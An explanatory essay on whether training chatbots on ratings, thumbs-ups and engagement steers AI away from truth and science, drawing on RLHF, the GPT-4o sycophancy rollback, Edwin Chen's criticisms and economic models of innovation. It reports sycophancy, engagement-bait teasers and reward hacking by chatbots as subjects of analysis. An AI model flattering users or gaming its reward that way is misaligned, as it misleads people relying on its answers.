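# Does optimising AI for engagement rather than truth threaten the direction of AI development?

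## How popularity can become a training goal for AI

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, computer programs that generate text. The companies behind them shape these models partly by what people like. They pay raters to choose between answers, count users' thumbs-ups, and watch how people react to a new version. Some people in and around the industry think this steers AI towards flattery and distraction and away from truth and scientific progress. One of them, Edwin Chen, whose company Surge AI supplies training data to AI developers, told Every (2026) that he worries about companies tuning chatbots for long sessions. Others reply that AI companies earn their money from accuracy, that popular products pay for research, or that the larger danger lies elsewhere.

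Popularity here means either engagement or approval. *Engagement* is how much people use a product, which companies measure by visits, session length, number of messages or return rate. *Approval* is how much people like an answer when they judge it, as shown by a vote, a rating or a thumbs-up. A company can use either as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that it optimises in place of the goal that people care about.

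### From predicting text to passing tests

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers give the model an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. They have it guess each next word or piece of a word, and adjust its internal numbers to make the right guess more likely. The resulting model has a lot of knowledge but has not been trained to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages, gives an example from a Meta model that had only been pretrained. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continued with the right name, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the 2009 calendar.

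Developers next collect good answers, from people or from other models, and train the model to imitate them. After this stage, called supervised fine-tuning, the model responds to a question with an answer. But the examples don't show which of two decent answers is better, or which kinds of answer to avoid.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, fills that gap by training the model towards answers that people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, showed them between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and had them rank the answers. They used these rankings to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers. Then they had the language model write new answers, scored each one with the reward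 model, and adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, a model with over a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

The newest stage replaces the reward model with a *verifiable reward*, a training score from an automatic check such as a unit test for a piece of code or the known answer to a maths problem. A wrong answer scores nothing, however appealing it is. Lambert traces the name of the method to late 2024 and estimates that DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, used only about 5% of the computing power for its R1 model on everything after pretraining. He also reports that this share has been growing since, and that companies now combine the stages in different ways. The method works only for tasks where someone can write an automatic check, and nobody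 has one for marriage advice.

### Where popularity gets in

The oldest way for popularity to become a training goal is through preference data. A rater's choice records which answer the rater liked better, and accuracy counts only as far as the rater notices it and cares. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because "this is what we really care about". Raters also bring in preferences that nobody asked for, such as a taste for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Lambert notes that such biases often fall outside the criteria a company would think to write down for its raters. Developers can also base preference data on correctness, for example by marking the correct solution to a maths problem as the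 preferred one.

Live users are a second source. Many chatbots put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and some occasionally show two answers and ask users to choose one. Some companies train on these clicks and others only use them to compare models, but outsiders can rarely check which. OpenAI has described one case in which it trained on them. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company tries to reward: correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to an update of GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. OpenAI believed that several changes together had weakened the main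 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

User ratings may reward flattery more than contractor ratings do. Contractors typically follow written instructions and rate answers to other people's questions, while users have no instructions and rate answers to their own questions, often about their own work or lives, so any flattery is directed at the person giving the rating. Researchers have noticed this problem even in paid data collection. Lambert mentions an open question, which he credits to John Schulman (a co-author of the InstructGPT paper), of whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers.

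Companies also run A/B tests, experiments that give two groups of users different versions of a product and compare what they do. OpenAI runs small ones before it releases an update and looks at thumbs, side-by-side choices and "usage patterns". Such a test changes nothing inside the model. It does help determine which version survives, and a company that makes several candidates, ships the one users like best, and repeats this for years will drift towards what users like even if no reward model ever contains a thumbs-up. In April 2025 some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the new model felt slightly off, while the users in the A/B test liked it. OpenAI went with the users. (The phrase "usage patterns" matters for the wider argument, because it is the one place in this account where engagement proper appears. The rest is approval.)

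Public leaderboards are the most indirect way that popularity can become a training goal. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the answer they prefer, or declare a tie. The votes affect a model only if a company decides to pursue a higher ranking and trains or selects its models accordingly.

### What a 60% majority does to a score

The step from votes to a training goal is short enough to work through by hand. Most reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Every answer gets a score, *r*, and the chance that a person prefers answer B to answer A depends only on the difference between the two scores:

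P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rB − rA)))

Equal scores give 50%. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing.

Now suppose that someone plans to open a café, pastes a budget into a chatbot and asks whether the plan works. The budget leaves out the rent. Answer A points this out and concludes that the café would lose money. Answer B praises the idea and calls the numbers solid. Developers show both to a group of raters, and 60% prefer B, perhaps because it is warmer and few of them read the budget line by line. Setting the formula equal to 0.6 gives exp(−(rB − rA)) = 0.4/0.6, so

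rB − rA = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

The flattering wrong answer scores about 0.41 higher, and the calculation never uses the rent. The 40% who chose A may well be the raters who checked, but their votes are counted in the same way as any other minority taste.

A 60% majority for flattery can produce a model that flatters much more than 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning pushes the model towards the higher-scoring answer. The usual restraint is a penalty for straying from the model's earlier behaviour, which Ouyang and colleagues added to stop the training from over-exploiting the reward model. If training reaches its mathematical optimum, the final odds of B against A equal the starting odds times exp((rB − rA)/β), where rA and rB are the answers' reward scores and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose a model starts out giving A and B equally often. With β = 1, it ends up giving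 B 60% of the time. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and it gives B about 98% of the time.

In practice, a reward model generalises from many comparisons rather than a single pair (InstructGPT's were drawn from 33,000 prompts). Where raters catch errors more often than they miss them, the same arithmetic pushes training towards accuracy. That seems to be roughly what happened with InstructGPT. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. The formula amplifies whatever most raters reward, whether that is accuracy or flattery.

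It also gives each answer only a single score. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that such scores can represent only preferences that have a consistent order. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores fits. A single score also can't record that people liked an answer at first but later regretted it.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once it is made a target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, discusses it in its chapter on RLHF alongside "reward hacking", in which a system gets a high score through behaviour that its designers did not want. Before a model is trained on ratings, the answers that people rate highly probably tend to be better. But training reinforces anything that raises the score. With some raters, that includes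 finding the missing rent, but also praise, length and tidy formatting. The more strongly a model is optimised for the score, the harder it is to tell which of these produced a high one.

### Liked, used, useful and true

The café example also shows how much the possible goals can differ. Suppose the owner gets answer B. She gives it a thumbs-up, which is approval. She comes back every evening for a month to work on the menu and the logo, which is engagement. Then the café opens, the rent falls due, and she wishes the chatbot had warned her. Her *considered satisfaction*, which is her verdict after living with the answer, is low. *Usefulness* is whether the answer helped her do what she was trying to do, and it did not. If an aunt had quietly paid the rent, the owner might have stayed satisfied for years, but the answer would have been no more useful. *Truth* is whether the answer's statements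 match the world, and "The numbers are solid" was already false on the first evening, whatever she felt about it.

A true answer can still be useless. For example, a correct history of coffee prices would not help an owner save a failing café. Engagement and approval can also conflict, because a user whose question is answered in one message may give a thumbs-up and then end the session.

Companies can measure approval within seconds and engagement within days. Considered satisfaction takes longer, and somebody has to go back and ask users. OpenAI's first statement on the GPT-4o episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the error to roughly this difference in timing, saying that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. For many requests the choice of measure doesn't matter. If someone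 wants a bug fixed and the program then runs, all five measures will usually agree. How often they disagree, and on which kinds of request, remains an open question.

### Two earlier cases: YouTube and Facebook

People who worry about engagement in AI usually have social media in mind. YouTube, a well-known example, began optimising for watch time to fix a bad proxy. It had been recommending videos by how many views they attracted, which rewarded suggestive thumbnails and misleading titles. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, the company switched its recommendations to watch time on 15 March 2012 because staff thought that continued watching was a better estimate of the value people got. Search followed in October, as Tubefilter's *YouTube Optimizes Search Results By Factoring In Time Watched* (2012) reported. In *Why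 We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube took more watching as a sign that viewers were happier, and added that it also meant more chances for revenue. Watch time did rise, but in the same post YouTube warned creators against gaming the new measure, because some were cutting their videos short to raise the share that viewers finished and others were stretching them out to collect minutes.

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts likely to start conversations, especially among friends and family (Mosseri, 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together*), and Mark Zuckerberg said he expected time on the site to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation of internal documents, found that the company was also motivated by a decline in comments and other activity. Its new measure, "meaningful social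 interactions", gave one point for a like, five for a reaction and thirty for a significant comment. Time spent did fall, and the number of daily users mostly improved. But many users said in Facebook's own surveys that their feeds had got worse, and company researchers wrote that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it attracted comments. One Polish party's staff estimated that the negative share of their posts had risen from half to 80%. Facebook answered that a ranking change is not the source of the world's divisions. Much of the evidence comes from staff memos and complaints from people with traffic at stake, which is far weaker than evidence from an experiment. The case is also an imperfect precedent for AI, because a feed selects among things that people have written, whereas a reward signal in training changes what the model itself writes.

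### Two claims that people run together

The claim that optimising for engagement is bad for AI can mean that individual models become less truthful, or that the whole field moves away from valuable work such as science. The second meaning concerns the *direction of innovation*, which is what kinds of technology get built rather than how fast.

Training on what people like may make chatbots less honest, and the pursuit of popularity may divert the industry's talent and computing power into entertainment, but neither claim implies the other. A company could sell a sycophantic chatbot and spend the profits on drug discovery. Most of those resources could also go into entertainment even if every chatbot on the market were honest. Researchers can test the first claim by comparing a model's answers before and after such training. Testing the second requires data on budgets, computing power and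 how researchers spend their time, as well as a guess about what they would have done otherwise, which no test of a model can supply.

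## The case for concern: what is easy to measure crowds out what matters

Edwin Chen thinks that chasing popularity makes chatbots worse, and he infers from this that an industry busy doing so will neglect curing cancer, solving poverty and understanding the universe. In a December 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast, *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini*, he said that AI companies were teaching their models "to chase dopamine instead of truth". He discussed engagement further in a June 2026 interview with Every.

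### Leaderboards, emails and "one weird trick"

Chen's main example of a bad target is the Arena leaderboard. He believes voters skim the two answers for about two seconds and pick whichever looks flashier. He says the easiest way to climb the ranking is to add bold text, double the number of emojis and triple the length, even if the answer becomes wrong. He said Surge had seen this in its own data but gave no figures. He added that AI companies can't simply ignore the ranking, because business customers ask the companies' sales staff why anyone should buy the model in fifth place.

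Chen also told Lenny's Podcast that researchers at AI companies say they will only get promoted if their model climbs the leaderboard, even though they expect this to make it less accurate. If that is right, it explains how a company whose staff care about accuracy could still produce a less accurate model. But the claim is hearsay from unnamed researchers at unnamed companies, and it concerns only leaderboards. Chen was more hypothetical about engagement. He told Every that if a model learned to end conversations, a product manager would see an important number fall on a dashboard, and that companies "may be" aiming for a billion daily users or a billion minutes of conversation. He gave no example of anyone whose promotion depended on session length. Much of his confidence seems to come from his years at social media companies, where he says optimising for engagement filled people's feeds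 with clickbait, bikinis, Bigfoot and skin diseases.

In his best-known example, as he told it in December, he asked Claude to help him draft an email and went through 30 versions in 30 minutes. He liked the result, then realised that the email hadn't mattered and that he would have preferred a model that told him to stop and send it. By June, a newer Claude model had done this, replying after about three rounds that the email was finished and that further changes were pointless.

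The example shows that a chatbot can waste a user's time while doing exactly what he asks. It is weak evidence that anyone trained the chatbot to do so. Chen kept asking for improvements, and a model trained only to be helpful would probably have kept supplying them. The 30 versions also came from Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, is the one company that Chen singled out for its principles. His best reply would be that the cause matters less than the remedy, because the newer model's behaviour shows that developers can train a model to save its users' time. But some users would hate such a model. Dan Shipper, who interviewed Chen for Every, pointed out that many people get upset when Claude questions their instructions.

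The other well-known example is harder to explain as mere obedience. Chen asked a chatbot, which he declined to name, what to do in Tokyo while he was there. It ended its answer by asking whether he wanted to know "one weird trick that locals do to stay warm". When he posted this on his company's Slack, colleagues replied with similar cases, including one in which someone asked about a broken refrigerator and was offered secrets about mice and rats. Nobody had requested these teasers, and they withhold information that the chatbot could have put in the answer. One would expect this from a system rewarded for getting another message. But the model could also have picked up the phrase from web pages in its training data, or from raters who like an offer of further help. The company, unlike outsiders, could find out which by checking whether the teasers became more common after it started training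 on user behaviour, or after an A/B test that favoured them.

Shipper himself doubted that the comparison with social media holds. He hadn't noticed ChatGPT or Claude trying to hook him, and he suggested this was because they learn about people differently. A social media feed learns from what people pause on, and he always pauses on adverts for horrible skin conditions that he doesn't have. A chatbot learns from what people tell it they want, and from things like their calendar and the book they are reading. This is a good objection as far as the conversation itself goes, but it doesn't help if the company trains the next version of the model on clicks and return visits, which are the same kind of evidence that a feed uses.

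Chen also has a commercial interest in the argument. Instead of crowd votes, he proposes having a physicist, a teacher or a programmer talk to the model about their own work and check its answers carefully, a service that Surge sells. According to the official page for the December interview, *The 100-person AI lab that became Anthropic and Google's secret weapon*, Surge passed $1 billion in revenue with fewer than 100 employees. Surge's researchers are also building new leaderboards to replace the ones Chen criticises. Anthropic, the company he praised, is a Surge customer.

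In Chen's defence, a supplier that works with developers' researchers every day is well placed to hear their complaints, and it takes some risk by criticising its customers. It seems reasonable to discount the claims for which he is the only source, mainly the promotion story and Surge's unpublished data, but the rest of his argument doesn't depend on trusting him.

### The argument in steps

Chen never sets his argument out formally. One fair reconstruction is:

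1. Companies can measure votes, visits and session length quickly and cheaply, while accuracy and lasting benefit are slow and expensive to measure. (*Factual*)
2. AI companies therefore set targets for votes and usage, and reward staff who meet them. (*Factual*)
3. People often vote for flashy answers and keep talking to flattering ones, even when other answers would serve them better. (*Factual*)
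4. As companies push harder on these targets, their models will become more flattering and less accurate. (*Prediction*)
5. The money, computing power and talent that go into this would otherwise go into more valuable work, such as science. (*Prediction*, about what would happen under different incentives)
6. AI that cures diseases or helps people grow is worth more than AI that holds their attention, even if people would choose the latter. (*Value judgement*)

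**Conclusion:** The pursuit of popularity is steering AI development in the wrong direction.

The first four steps concern only the quality of chatbots. The fifth extends the argument to the whole field, and Chen says the least in its defence.

The first step has an exception in maths and programming, where developers can often check accuracy automatically. Chen distrusts these checks too. He told Lenny's Podcast that many benchmarks contain wrong answers, and that companies can improve more easily on problems with objective answers than on messy real work. He said this is why models could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still have trouble reading a PDF. He gave Every a similar example from fiction. Some models put a metaphor in every sentence, and he suspects a scoring rule awarded points for imagery.

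These examples support the general worry about proxies, but they make popularity look like a smaller part of the problem. A company that ignored engagement data and leaderboard votes would still need some measure of progress, and its models could still learn to exploit that measure.

The value judgement has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form is that companies should not give people things they will regret. Chen's email fits this, because he decided afterwards that the half hour was wasted. Almost everyone can accept this form, including people who see nothing wrong with entertainment. The stronger form is that AI should serve science and personal growth even when people enjoy the distraction and never regret it. Chen seems to hold this view, since he complains that companies are building for "the types of people who buy tabloids". A critic can reply that adults are entitled to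 buy tabloids. The conclusion about the direction of AI depends on the stronger form, unless users regret most of the distraction, which researchers could ask them about.

### Why staff neglect the work that pays less

The second and fourth steps have a well-known counterpart in economics. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer whose workers divide their effort among several tasks, and helps to show when paying workers for one task harms their work on another.

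Take a product team that can work on attracting visits, *v*, or on improving accuracy, *a*. The company pays a bonus of 2 for each unit of work on visits and 1 for each unit on accuracy. Work also costs the team something, such as late nights. Suppose first that this cost depends only on total effort and equals ½(v + a)². The team then wants to maximise

2v + a − ½(v + a)²

Whenever the team's plan includes some accuracy work, moving one unit of effort from accuracy to visits raises its bonus by 1 without changing its total effort, and so without changing its cost. The team therefore does no accuracy work and chooses the amount of work on visits, v, that maximises 2v − ½v², which is v = 2.

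Raising the accuracy bonus from 1 to 1.9 would change nothing, because visits would still pay more. Team members who responded to their bonuses would still favour visits, even if they all believed that accuracy matters more.

The company could pay 3 for accuracy instead, but then it would have to measure accuracy well. If its measure is noisy, the bonuses depend partly on luck, which employees dislike. If the measure is biased, employees will find ways to score well without being more accurate. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that their model can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when good, objective measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives. Without a bonus for the measured task, workers have less reason to abandon the unmeasured one. An AI company following this reasoning would stop using leaderboard positions in promotion decisions, even before it had a better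 measure.

The extreme result depends on the assumption about cost. In practice, a team may contain a designer who would be no use at fact-checking and a fact-checker who would be no use at design. A more general cost is

½v² + ½a² + kva

where *k* is how much extra work on one task raises the cost of working on the other. With k = 1, this is the same as the cost above. With k = 0, the tasks don't compete at all, and the team does two units of work on visits and one on accuracy. The bonus for visits takes nothing away from accuracy. With k = 0.25, the team does about 1.87 units on visits and 0.53 on accuracy. Accuracy work falls to zero at k = 0.5 and stays there for higher values. So with these bonuses, complete crowding out doesn't require the tasks to be perfect substitutes, but they do have to compete fairly strongly.

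The team's choice also depends on whether accuracy attracts users. In the earlier case where only total effort matters, if each unit of accuracy work also brings in *s* units of visits, and the company pays the usual bonus for those visits, accuracy work pays 1 + 2*s*. The team still puts everything into visits if *s* is below one half, but puts everything into accuracy if *s* is above one half, even though the bonuses haven't changed. People who think that the market rewards accuracy are in effect claiming that *s* is large, at least for customers who notice mistakes.

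All of this is about employees, and it applies only loosely to training a model. An answer can be both correct and pleasant, and for most questions the two goals hardly compete. They do compete when the truth is unwelcome, as with the missing rent in the café budget, and a reward that puts more weight on being liked will then favour the pleasant answer.

### How a market can choose the wrong technology

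Even if every AI company drops its bonuses for visits, the industry could still work on the wrong things. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) argues that markets can systematically distort the direction of innovation. Acemoglu doesn't want governments to take over research. He thinks competing companies and scientists are best placed to try out new methods, but that systemic factors can still send them the wrong way.

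One such factor is a difference in markups, meaning how far above cost a company can price its product. Another is externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside the sale. Suppose a company can afford only one of two projects, which cost the same. A tool for biologists would be worth 10 to society, but the company would earn only 2 because most of the benefit would go to other laboratories and future patients. A companion chatbot would be worth 4 to society, and the company would earn 3. If the company builds the chatbot, society is worse off by 6 than if it had built the tool, even though its managers have made no mistake and its customers are happy.

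This happens in medicine. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in an interview with Cleo Abram for Huge Conversations that drug companies neglect diseases such as malaria and leishmaniasis because most of the people who have them are poor.

Acemoglu combined data from several studies with rough estimates of markups and externalities, and found suggestive evidence of substantial distortions in industrial automation, health care and energy. Extending this to chatbots is only an analogy until someone estimates how much of a scientific tool's value its developer fails to capture, and compares that with the same estimate for a consumer chatbot. The comparison might not favour Chen, because if a free chatbot helps millions of people with tax forms and homework, its developer also captures only a small part of the benefit.

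Competition can distort research. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Squintani and Hopenhayn, 2016) found that competing innovators put too much effort into areas with high returns, and would do so even if their profits matched the social value of their work.

A race for a single prize shows how such crowding can arise. Suppose nine teams are pursuing an invention worth 100 and have a 90% chance between them of finding it. A tenth team would raise that chance to 91%. If all ten are equally likely to win, the newcomer can expect to earn 9.1, but it adds only 1 to what society can expect, because the other 8.1 comes from what its rivals could have expected to earn. In a quieter field, it might have a 25% chance at an invention worth 20 that nobody else is pursuing, which would add 5 for society. The team still joins the race, because it can expect to earn more there.

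This describes AI better than the story about neglected diseases does, since several well-funded companies are building very similar products. But it would apply equally if they were all competing to build the most accurate assistant for lawyers. The crowding comes from high returns, and engagement is only one possible source of those.

### From worse chatbots to a misdirected field

Hassabis is better placed than most people to say what AI might have done instead, because he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. He told the Guardian that if he'd had his way, he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". He stood by the remark when Abram read it to him on Huge Conversations. In his ideal world, he said, the best scientists would have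 worked on general AI together, much as physicists do at CERN, and taken perhaps a decade or two longer. Meanwhile, they would have built "many types of AlphaFolds", narrow systems that each do one job, and people would already have had the benefits.

This is close to Chen's conclusion, but Hassabis reaches it by another route. He blames a "ferocious commercial pressure race" and the rivalry between the United States and China, and he doesn't mention engagement. He also gives a technical reason for the turn towards chatbots. Researchers had expected language to require several more breakthroughs, and it turned out to need far less than that. On this account, the field went where progress was suddenly easy, and it might have done so even if no company had ever counted a visit. (The two explanations are compatible, since ChatGPT's popularity told everyone else that this particular piece of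 easy progress was worth a great deal of money.)

Hassabis does not think the race has been all bad. Progress is faster, he says, and the public gets to use systems only three to six months behind those in the laboratories, which gives society time to adjust. Millions of users also find flaws that no internal test would. He regrets the haste as much as the direction. A slower and more careful field could have produced more scientific tools for narrow tasks, but it might also have had weaker general models to build them with.

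In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) raise a broader objection to chatbots. They argue that the industry's convergence on conversation since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 reflects a choice about values rather than a neutral design decision. As alternatives, they cite specialised systems such as AlphaFold and the weather-forecasting model FourCastNet.

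Ghosh and colleagues describe some of the same problems that Chen does. They write that chatbots usually give a single confident answer, rarely signal that it is open to dispute, and often end by offering the user several ways to continue. Chen wants a better chatbot, but Ghosh and colleagues would object even to a perfectly honest one, because they think that asking a machine for finished answers weakens people's own judgement. For many tasks they would replace the conversation with sliders, simulations or structured searches that let users see how the output changes with the input.

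Their account of how the field gets stuck is also more specific than his. As money and talent gather around chatbots, they argue, other kinds of AI become harder to obtain, so people rely on chatbots more, which attracts further investment. This could explain how worse chatbots lead to a misdirected field. However, the paper has much better evidence for the harms of chatbots than for the decline of other kinds of AI. It gives examples of that decline but doesn't measure how much money or how many researchers have moved. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that conversation has real benefits for some people, including language learners and people with certain disabilities, and that nobody has yet studied the long-term effects. They also mention recent products from Anthropic and Google that rely less on open-ended chat, which suggests that the field has not fully converged on chatbots.

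They disagree with Chen about what companies will do next. They cite an experiment in which models from different developers, when asked for a metaphor about time, all gave one of two answers, which they attribute to similar data and training methods. Chen told Lenny's Podcast that he used to expect models to become this similar. He now thinks they will grow apart as each company's values shape what it optimises for, just as Google and Facebook would have built very different search engines. If he is right, some companies will probably optimise for engagement and others won't, so the field will divide instead of all moving in the wrong direction.

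The most direct reply to these critics is that the scientific work is still going on. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 3 million researchers use AlphaFold, and that Isomorphic Labs, which Google spun out to design drugs with AlphaFold's successors, had reached preclinical trials of cancer drugs and hoped to begin clinical trials by the end of the year. Hassabis said it had 18 or 19 drug programmes. AlphaFold is weak evidence that this work has continued, because DeepMind had solved the problem by 2021, before ChatGPT and the race that followed. AlphaGenome, which predicts whether a change at a single position in someone's DNA is likely to cause disease, is better evidence because DeepMind released it during the race. Still, DeepMind has an unusual history and a Nobel laureate in charge, so we can infer little from it about the rest of the industry.

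Chen supplied some of the strongest counter-evidence himself. In June 2026, he told Every that AI models had begun to solve open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and that one of OpenAI's models had disproved an Erdős conjecture with methods that amazed leading researchers. Six months earlier, he had agreed with the host of Lenny's Podcast that bad targets were slowing progress towards artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and had put AGI a decade or more away. By June he could imagine AI winning a Fields Medal or a Nobel Prize within five years. The two forecasts use different definitions, so they show only roughly how his views changed, but the change isn't what one would expect from someone who believed the field was becoming badly distracted.

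He could answer that these results show the field's speed, not its direction. An industry that doubles its spending every year can produce more mathematics than ever while devoting a shrinking share of its effort to it, and no list of achievements includes the results that a larger share would have produced.

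## The case against: AI companies are paid for accuracy

Chen's argument assumes that AI companies gain from holding people's attention, as social media companies do. Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, thinks attention is not their main incentive. "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", published on his blog on 3 March 2026, calls language models a "technocratising" force, meaning that they shift influence over public opinion back towards experts. Social media had shifted it away from them by letting anyone reach a mass audience without going through an editor. According to a summary of the essay by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Williams described chatbots as "a kind of anti-social media".

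Williams was writing about politics rather than answering Chen, but his argument rests partly on a claim about how AI companies make money. If that claim is right, a company that sets its staff targets for votes and session length is working against its own interests, and we would expect it to stop.

### Why an AI company might want to be right

Williams, quoted in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026), argues that AI companies hope to get rich by giving everyone expert-level intelligence, and that a partisan or misinformed product would get in the way. So would the lawsuits and bad publicity that follow when a chatbot says something false and dangerous.

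Kotran (2026) says in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* that developers are not altruistic and build primarily for businesses, because lawyers, bankers and consultants have no use for a model that gets its facts wrong. Eric Levitz likewise argues in Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) that a law firm won't pay for a badly wrong summary of case law, even if the errors are more entertaining than the truth. A social media company, by contrast, loses nothing when a flat-Earth video outperforms an astrophysics lecture, since it earns its money from the viewer's time.

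This helps the general public only if the accuracy that law firms pay for reaches everyone else. Levitz admits that a company could in principle build a model that is careful when used for work and flattering when used at home. But he doubts that this is easy in practice, because a bias added for one purpose tends to make the model worse for others. His example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* reports that in 2025 xAI instructed Grok to treat media viewpoints as biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI had to reverse many of the changes.

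That is good evidence that crude tampering can backfire. It says less about flattery, which is a smaller change and harder to spot. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update even though it already had business customers to lose. (A defender of the market would add that it soon withdrew it.)

Easy switching is also supposed to keep AI companies honest. Someone who leaves a chatbot mostly loses some saved conversations, rather than the friends and followers they would leave behind on a social network. A reader of Noahpinion, Noah Smith's economics blog, argued in a comment that AI companies have more reason to treat users well than much of the internet does, because their customers pay and can easily switch.

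But easy switching rewards a company for giving people what they want, and they may want flattery. In The UnPopulist's panel discussion *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*, Clay Shirky, who oversees AI in education at New York University, said GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than the model before it. Users objected so strongly, he said, that within 72 hours of the launch OpenAI promised to bring the old model back. Shirky thinks the market pushes OpenAI almost entirely towards telling people what they want to hear. That seems too strong, since OpenAI did choose to launch the less flattering model, but the customers who threatened to leave were not asking for more accuracy.

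A company's financial incentive to avoid a mistake depends largely on how soon the customer discovers it. If a lawyer cites a case that doesn't exist, the judge will probably point it out. The café owner whose chatbot overlooked the rent was also asking a business question, but she discovered the mistake months later. Even at a law firm, a partner who asks whether her argument is strong may enjoy hearing that it is, and if she loses, she can blame the jury. So whether companies are paid to avoid an error or can get away with it doesn't depend simply on whether the customer is a business.

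### One answer for everybody

Another argument would hold even if nobody paid for chatbots. In *Pro-social media*, Matthews distinguishes media that make people's views of reality diverge from media that make them converge. The printing press and social media are in the first group, and American network television is in the second. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were showing one of three newscasts, and with so few competitors, the networks had little to gain from being different.

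Matthews expects chatbots to work more like network television than like a feed. A feed picks items that are likely to hold each user's attention, whereas a chatbot gives everyone roughly the same answer until they supply some context. He cites an OpenAI study which found that about half of ChatGPT use is asking something, rather than producing writing or completing a task. Kotran cites a 2026 Pew survey in which 42% of American adults said they used chatbots to search for information, more than for any other purpose.

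Grok is again the favourite example. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, Musk, who owns Grok, claimed on X that she had tried to run people over. When somebody asked Grok to check this against the video, its answer contradicted him. Matthews found that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers about the shooting.

*Will AI kill off populism?* (Hanania, 2026), which takes up Williams's argument, attributes this sort of behaviour to training on almost everything people have written, with a tilt towards sources that elites find credible. The Argument adds that only a few companies can afford to train the leading models, and that their researchers come from the same small labour market. If this is right, chatbots agree with each other as much because they share data and methods as because anyone wants to sell accuracy.

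Agreement is also a poor measure of truth. Matthews recalls that CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith in 1961 for siding with the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses. The networks had converged on a view and had little tolerance for his. Roper worries about ownership. He thinks the AI companies are becoming gatekeepers, as newspaper owners once were, with even less interest in challenging the powerful.

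### What happens when people talk to a chatbot

In the best-known experiment on this side of the argument, published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed in and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, then argued against that evidence over three rounds, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

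Williams has a plausible explanation, which Noah Smith quotes in an essay republished by Asia Times. Williams says that a model can politely answer each person's particular doubts without getting tired. Human experts are often rude or condescending, so agreeing with them can feel like losing. Levitz adds that conversations with chatbots are usually private, which makes it easier to concede.

The experiment shows that people will accept unwelcome corrections from a chatbot, so a company that told its users the truth would not necessarily drive them away. This counts against Chen's argument. But the researchers had instructed the model to change people's minds. Companies choose what their models do, and one that is afraid of annoying its customers can train its model to agree with them.

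Later studies have had mixed results. Vox reports that in several studies, people who discussed climate change or vaccine safety with a model became less sceptical of the scientific consensus. Smith is hopeful about this, but cites in a footnote a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which found that models persuade people by giving them large amounts of information, that much of this information is wrong, and that people often end up with less accurate beliefs than they started with.

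A study by Renault and colleagues, which Smith also describes, examined how chatbots behave when nobody has told them to persuade. The researchers collected about 1.67 million fact-checking requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity, a rival chatbot, between February and September 2025. The two chatbots agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and on 13.6% one called the claim true and the other false. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time. In a separate experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading the chatbots' verdicts improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies.

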